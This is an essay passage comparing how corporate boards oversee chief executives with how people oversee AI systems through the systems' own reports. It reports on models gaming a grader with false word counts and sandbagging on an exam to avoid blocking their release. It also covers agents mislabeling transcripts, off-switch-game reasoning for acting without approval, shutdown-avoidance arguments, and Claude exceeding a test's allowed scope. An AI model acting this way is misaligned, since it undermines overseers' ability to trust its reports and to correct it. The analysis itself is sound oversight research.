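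Jennis is seeking compensation for Nvidia's losses, which he says might include losses on a $290 billion share buyback plan. The board authorized the plan in 2025, when he alleges Huang's concealment was inflating the share price. If a company pays $100 for shares that would have sold for $80 had investors known the truth, its remaining shareholders are $20 worse off. Any loss would be the overpayment on shares Nvidia bought while the price was inflated, not the whole $290 billion. Jennis would also have to show that there was something to conceal when Nvidia bought the shares, and Reuters reported that it was unclear when the relationship became intimate.

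If Huang misled the directors in 2025, as alleged, they have a good defense for approving the buyback. Their decision to rehire him is harder to defend, because by November 23, 2026, they already knew that he had misled people at the company.

### When others can undo a dismissal

Both boards had the legal power to remove their chief executive, and both used it. The earlier option calculation assumed that a dismissal lasts. If other people instead reverse half of all dismissals, good and bad alike, and a dismissal costs 0.5σ whether or not it lasts, a fully informed board can expect to keep only half of any improvement. It should therefore dismiss a chief executive only if they are at least σ below average. Its right to dismiss is then worth 0.042σ, compared with 0.198σ if dismissals last.

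The right was worth exactly as much to a board whose dismissals always lasted but that learned only a quarter of the variance in ability. In general, if a share q of dismissals lasts, the option's value changes as if ρ were multiplied by q². The two problems also compound, so the right is worth only about 0.002σ to a board that learns a quarter of the variance and sees half its dismissals reversed.

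However, people who reverse a dismissal may know something the directors don't. If they mostly reverse mistaken dismissals, their power to intervene helps the company. OpenAI's staff had worked with Altman every day, and Murati's testimony shows that someone could know the case against him and still want him back. But most of those who signed the letter had not seen Sutskever's memo, and they had their jobs and shares to consider. They may have been right that OpenAI would collapse without Altman while knowing little about whether he had been honest with the board.

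OpenAI's directors got their information from inside the company, and they still had it after they lost the power to act on it. They could dismiss Altman but could not make employees work for his replacement. Before acting, a board in that position could line up a successor and gather evidence it can publish. But each step involves more people, which makes the chief executive more likely to find out.

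Nvidia's directors learned the most important facts from newspapers, and they reversed themselves even though staff made no comparable threat. The president had no legal authority to reappoint Huang, but his support made it harder to keep Huang out. Peter Cohan, a management professor, told the Associated Press that Huang had seen that he could do anything he wanted. If Huang believes that, the threat of another dismissal gives him less reason to be candid, even though the board's legal power has not changed.

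The directors can still dismiss him when their investigators report. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, told Reuters that this was the most likely outcome, although the board would be reversing a decision it had made days earlier. Bill Birmingham, who heads research at an investment firm, thought the directors were very unlikely to act before they had the findings. Shareholders will vote on the directors in June.

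## What carries over to people who oversee AI systems through the systems' own reports?

An overseer here means anyone who can restrict, retrain or shut down an AI system. Like a board's right to dismiss a chief executive, that power is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. Journalists sometimes tell directors what a chief executive has kept from them. Overseers of AI systems can't count on that kind of help, because most of the relevant records are inside the companies that build the systems. AI systems also write some of the reports on those companies' work.

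### Reports that AI systems already supply

Anthropic develops the Claude models and uses them in its own research. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

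*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude then researched how people and AI had divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "AI-led" is the level just below full autonomy. The figure for February was under 1%.

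If Anthropic used the same rater for both months, a habit of overrating AI's role would not easily explain a jump that large. The level is less certain than the trend, but people could check it by rating a random sample of tasks themselves. A sample of 200 tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about six percentage points.

AI systems can give wrong ratings deliberately as well as carelessly. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models working as agents mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. These simulations don't show that Claude's ratings of Anthropic's research were dishonest, but they do show why an overseer might want a second source.

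The people who review Anthropic's agents depend on software to choose which transcripts they see, much as directors depend on managers to choose what goes into the board papers. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person.

A polished write-up can also hide weak work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Those researchers were unusually good judges because they had just worked on the same problems, and most overseers will know less about the task.

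### Why an AI with the same goals might not wait for approval

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, provide the closest formal counterpart to the board's problem. Their game has two players, a human and an AI assistant:

1. Chance determines the situation. The human observes one part of it and the AI another.
2. The AI carries out a proposed action at once, waits for the human's decision, or switches itself off. Acting at once means that it has disabled its off switch.
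3. If the AI waits, the human either approves the action or switches the AI off.
4. Both players receive the same payoff.

In this game the AI wants exactly what the human wants, whereas chief executives in most of the models of boards have their own interests to protect. In the original version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the human also knew everything the AI knew, and an AI that was unsure of the human's preferences had no reason to avoid being switched off. Garber and colleagues find that private information can give the AI a reason to avoid it, even if the human is perfectly rational.

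In the main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code for the job is of an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Payoff from running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

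Suppose the AI always waits. A person with version 1.0 would lose 1 on average by approving, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 would gain 2 on average, so they approve. The code then runs only in the two version 2.0 cases, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI and the person do better if the AI runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is new. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Running old code immediately helps because it does little harm on the wrong system, and the person might have refused it without being able to see that it would have worked. If the AI could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could choose correctly every time. The AI could then always wait, and the average would rise to 2.

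Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. The AI loses nothing by always waiting if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and it loses nothing by never waiting if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. They also show that a little communication from the AI can make it wait less, so better communication does not necessarily move it steadily towards waiting.

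Suppose the code can now be of three types and the person has one of four equally likely machines:

| Payoff from running the code | Type A (10% of cases) | Type B (10%) | Type C (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +50 | −100 | −2.5 |
| Machine 2 | −100 | +50 | −2.5 |
| Machine 3 | −100 | −100 | +3.75 |
| Machine 4 | +100 | +100 | +12.5 |

- **With no messages,** the AI does best by always waiting. The person approves only on machine 4, where everything works, and the average payoff is 7.5.
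- **With two possible messages,** the AI uses one for type A and the other for type B, and runs type C without asking. The average rises to 9.75, but the AI now waits in only 20% of cases.
- **With three possible messages,** it can name every type. It always waits again, and the average is 10.75.

With two messages, the AI could keep waiting on type C only by giving it the same label as one of the dangerous types. If C shared a label with B, the person would approve on machines 2 and 4, and type C would earn an average of 2.5. It earns about 2.8 if the AI simply runs it every time. (These payoffs are slightly different from those that Garber and colleagues use in their proof. With theirs, sharing a label does exactly as well as acting alone, so the AI has no strict reason to stop waiting.)

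The lesson that a limited reporting channel can reduce deference comes from a formal model, and applying it to companies is an inference. A chief executive who gets one page for a summary in the board papers might use it for the two riskiest decisions and stop bringing routine ones to the board. This chief executive could be entirely loyal, unlike Adams and Ferreira's, who keeps quiet out of self-interest.

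In the model, less waiting is not a failure, since both players end up better off. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff may leave out some of what people care about. An overseer might value the ability to intervene for its own sake, or as protection in case the AI's goals are wrong.

In the model, giving the human more information can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the AI's choice to wait reveals about the situation. Even an AI with the same goals as the human could therefore have a reason to leave the human less informed.

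The game shows that shared goals are not enough to guarantee deference when the two sides know different things. But it covers only one decision, and it assumes that getting human feedback carries no penalty and that both players know the rules. Garber and colleagues don't know how often their examples resemble real situations.

### Is there a counterpart to the friendly board?

In the friendly-board model, a chief executive shares more information with directors who are less likely to use it against the executive. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to penalize a model in training for what it reveals. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing a model for expressing bad intentions in its visible reasoning could teach it to hide those intentions while continuing to misbehave.

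OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to follow its answer with a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it did. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the score for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a task can admit it and keep the reward for cheating.

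*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. Chief executives rarely have an equivalent. Severance comes closest, because it pays them to reveal that they are doing badly, but they still lose the job.

The argument doesn't assume that the scoring model is hard to fool. If a false confession gets past the scoring model half the time, an honest confession is still the better choice as long as it is accepted more than half the time. It often should be, because a model that cheated can show how it did so. On a hard task, by contrast, an honest attempt might succeed 10% of the time and a trick 50% of the time, in which case training rewards the trick.

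OpenAI tested this with a writing task that specified the number of words in each sentence. The scoring model was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit this by printing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count. The scoring model became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the trained model's confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all the failures.

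Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of answers. That figure counts all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 10% if the model misbehaved in 44% of answers, and 40% if it misbehaved in 11%. OpenAI attributes most of the missed cases to confusion rather than deceit, and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

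In a later test, training seemed to make confessions worse for one kind of misbehavior, deliberately doing badly on an exam to avoid a high score that would stop the model's release. Barak and colleagues found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not give the reason. The reason matters to an overseer because wrong answers alone could be a sign of low ability.

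Confessions may also fail to reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, a weakness Boeing's shareholders saw in its board's reporting. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen even if a model answers honestly when asked about a particular problem. They suggest that the model's visible reasoning may be better at exposing unexpected problems. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession, though those tests were not designed with confessions in mind.

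Confession training does not prove that overseers can get honest reports and still act on them freely. The promise not to penalize a confession applies to training, but a developer will also want to use confessions to decide which models to release. The friendly-board trade-off could then return. This is an inference that OpenAI's experiments did not test.

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, half of which misbehave, and 80% of the misbehaving ones confess. If the developer discards those 40, ten of the remaining 60 misbehave. Acting on the confessions was worthwhile because it cut the share of bad versions from 50% to 17%, but none of the remaining ten confesses. If the developer builds its next models from the survivors and repeats the process, it may gradually select for models that misbehave without confessing. Keeping some confessions out of release decisions would avoid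 this, but the developer would be ignoring evidence it already has.

### What outside reviewers could see at Anthropic

An overseer who distrusts an AI system's reports can bring in an outside reviewer, as boards do with auditors. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's published risk assessments on several occasions, with different access each time.

One of these reviews concerned Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had shared some unpublished material, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report.

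Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Claude, the system being assessed, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. One listed limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

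METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change while the company reviewed the draft. A reviewer in this position can find gaps in an argument and thin evidence, but it can't discover a relevant fact that the company left out, just as Enron's directors couldn't from their board papers.

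The terms then improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. It also gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report).

METR used this greater access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

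METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and to describe the important ones in general terms. The public therefore can't check the conclusions and has to trust METR, as shareholders trust an auditor whose working papers they never see.

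Auditors have accounting standards, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on those tests. Giving an outsider full access does not solve this, because the outsider may not know what to measure either.

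### Where AI systems differ from chief executives

Developers can put the same AI system into the same situation repeatedly and count what happens. A board sees a chief executive's career only once, so directors cannot estimate in this way how likely the executive is to mislead them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 11% and 35%.

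Many weak signals can together provide good evidence. In the earlier option calculation, the right to dismiss was almost worthless when one signal revealed 4% of the variance, but 43 independent signals of that quality would together reveal about 64%. This conclusion is an inference, and it fails if the signals' errors are not independent. For example, a model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them could mislead the overseer in the same direction every time.

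AI systems also leave far more complete records than executives do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In the first search, AI agents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.

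That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts while gathering files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed such signs. This new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

No audit committee could read everything a chief executive had written and done at work. But even with access to the records, the first search missed some, and an outsider's request helped expose the gap. The larger search also used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of problems together miss only 4%, but if they share the same blind spots, they still miss 20%. Overseers should therefore prefer a second check that differs from the first, such as another company's model or human review of a sample.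 This too is an inference, though the importance of the external auditor's replacement at WorldCom supports it.

Some of the economics of boards doesn't apply to AI systems. An AI system has no career, reputation among employers or severance to consider, so a developer can't use them to make it candid. It may still have a reason to avoid being shut down. Garber and colleagues cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a system with almost any goal couldn't achieve it after being switched off. Severance wouldn't remove this reason, because it comes from the goal itself.

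Developers can shape the system they oversee through training, a tool that boards lack. A developer that judges badly may therefore train the system to produce misleading reports, whereas a board's misjudgment may leave the wrong chief executive in place. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the model learned to print false totals because the scoring model rewarded them, though nobody intended this. Directors who approve every optimistic forecast may influence managers in a similar way, but more slowly, and managers arrive with habits and principles of their own.

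Shutting down an AI system also differs from dismissing a person. In the option calculation, the replacement came from the same pool as the incumbent but was otherwise unrelated. A developer's next model may share much of its predecessor's training, and therefore its faults. Other copies of the old model may still be running. People who depend on the old model may press for its return, as people did for OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. But a developer that keeps an earlier version can go back to it the same day and already has a record of how it behaved, while a board that dismisses its chief executive usually has to start with someone it knows less well.
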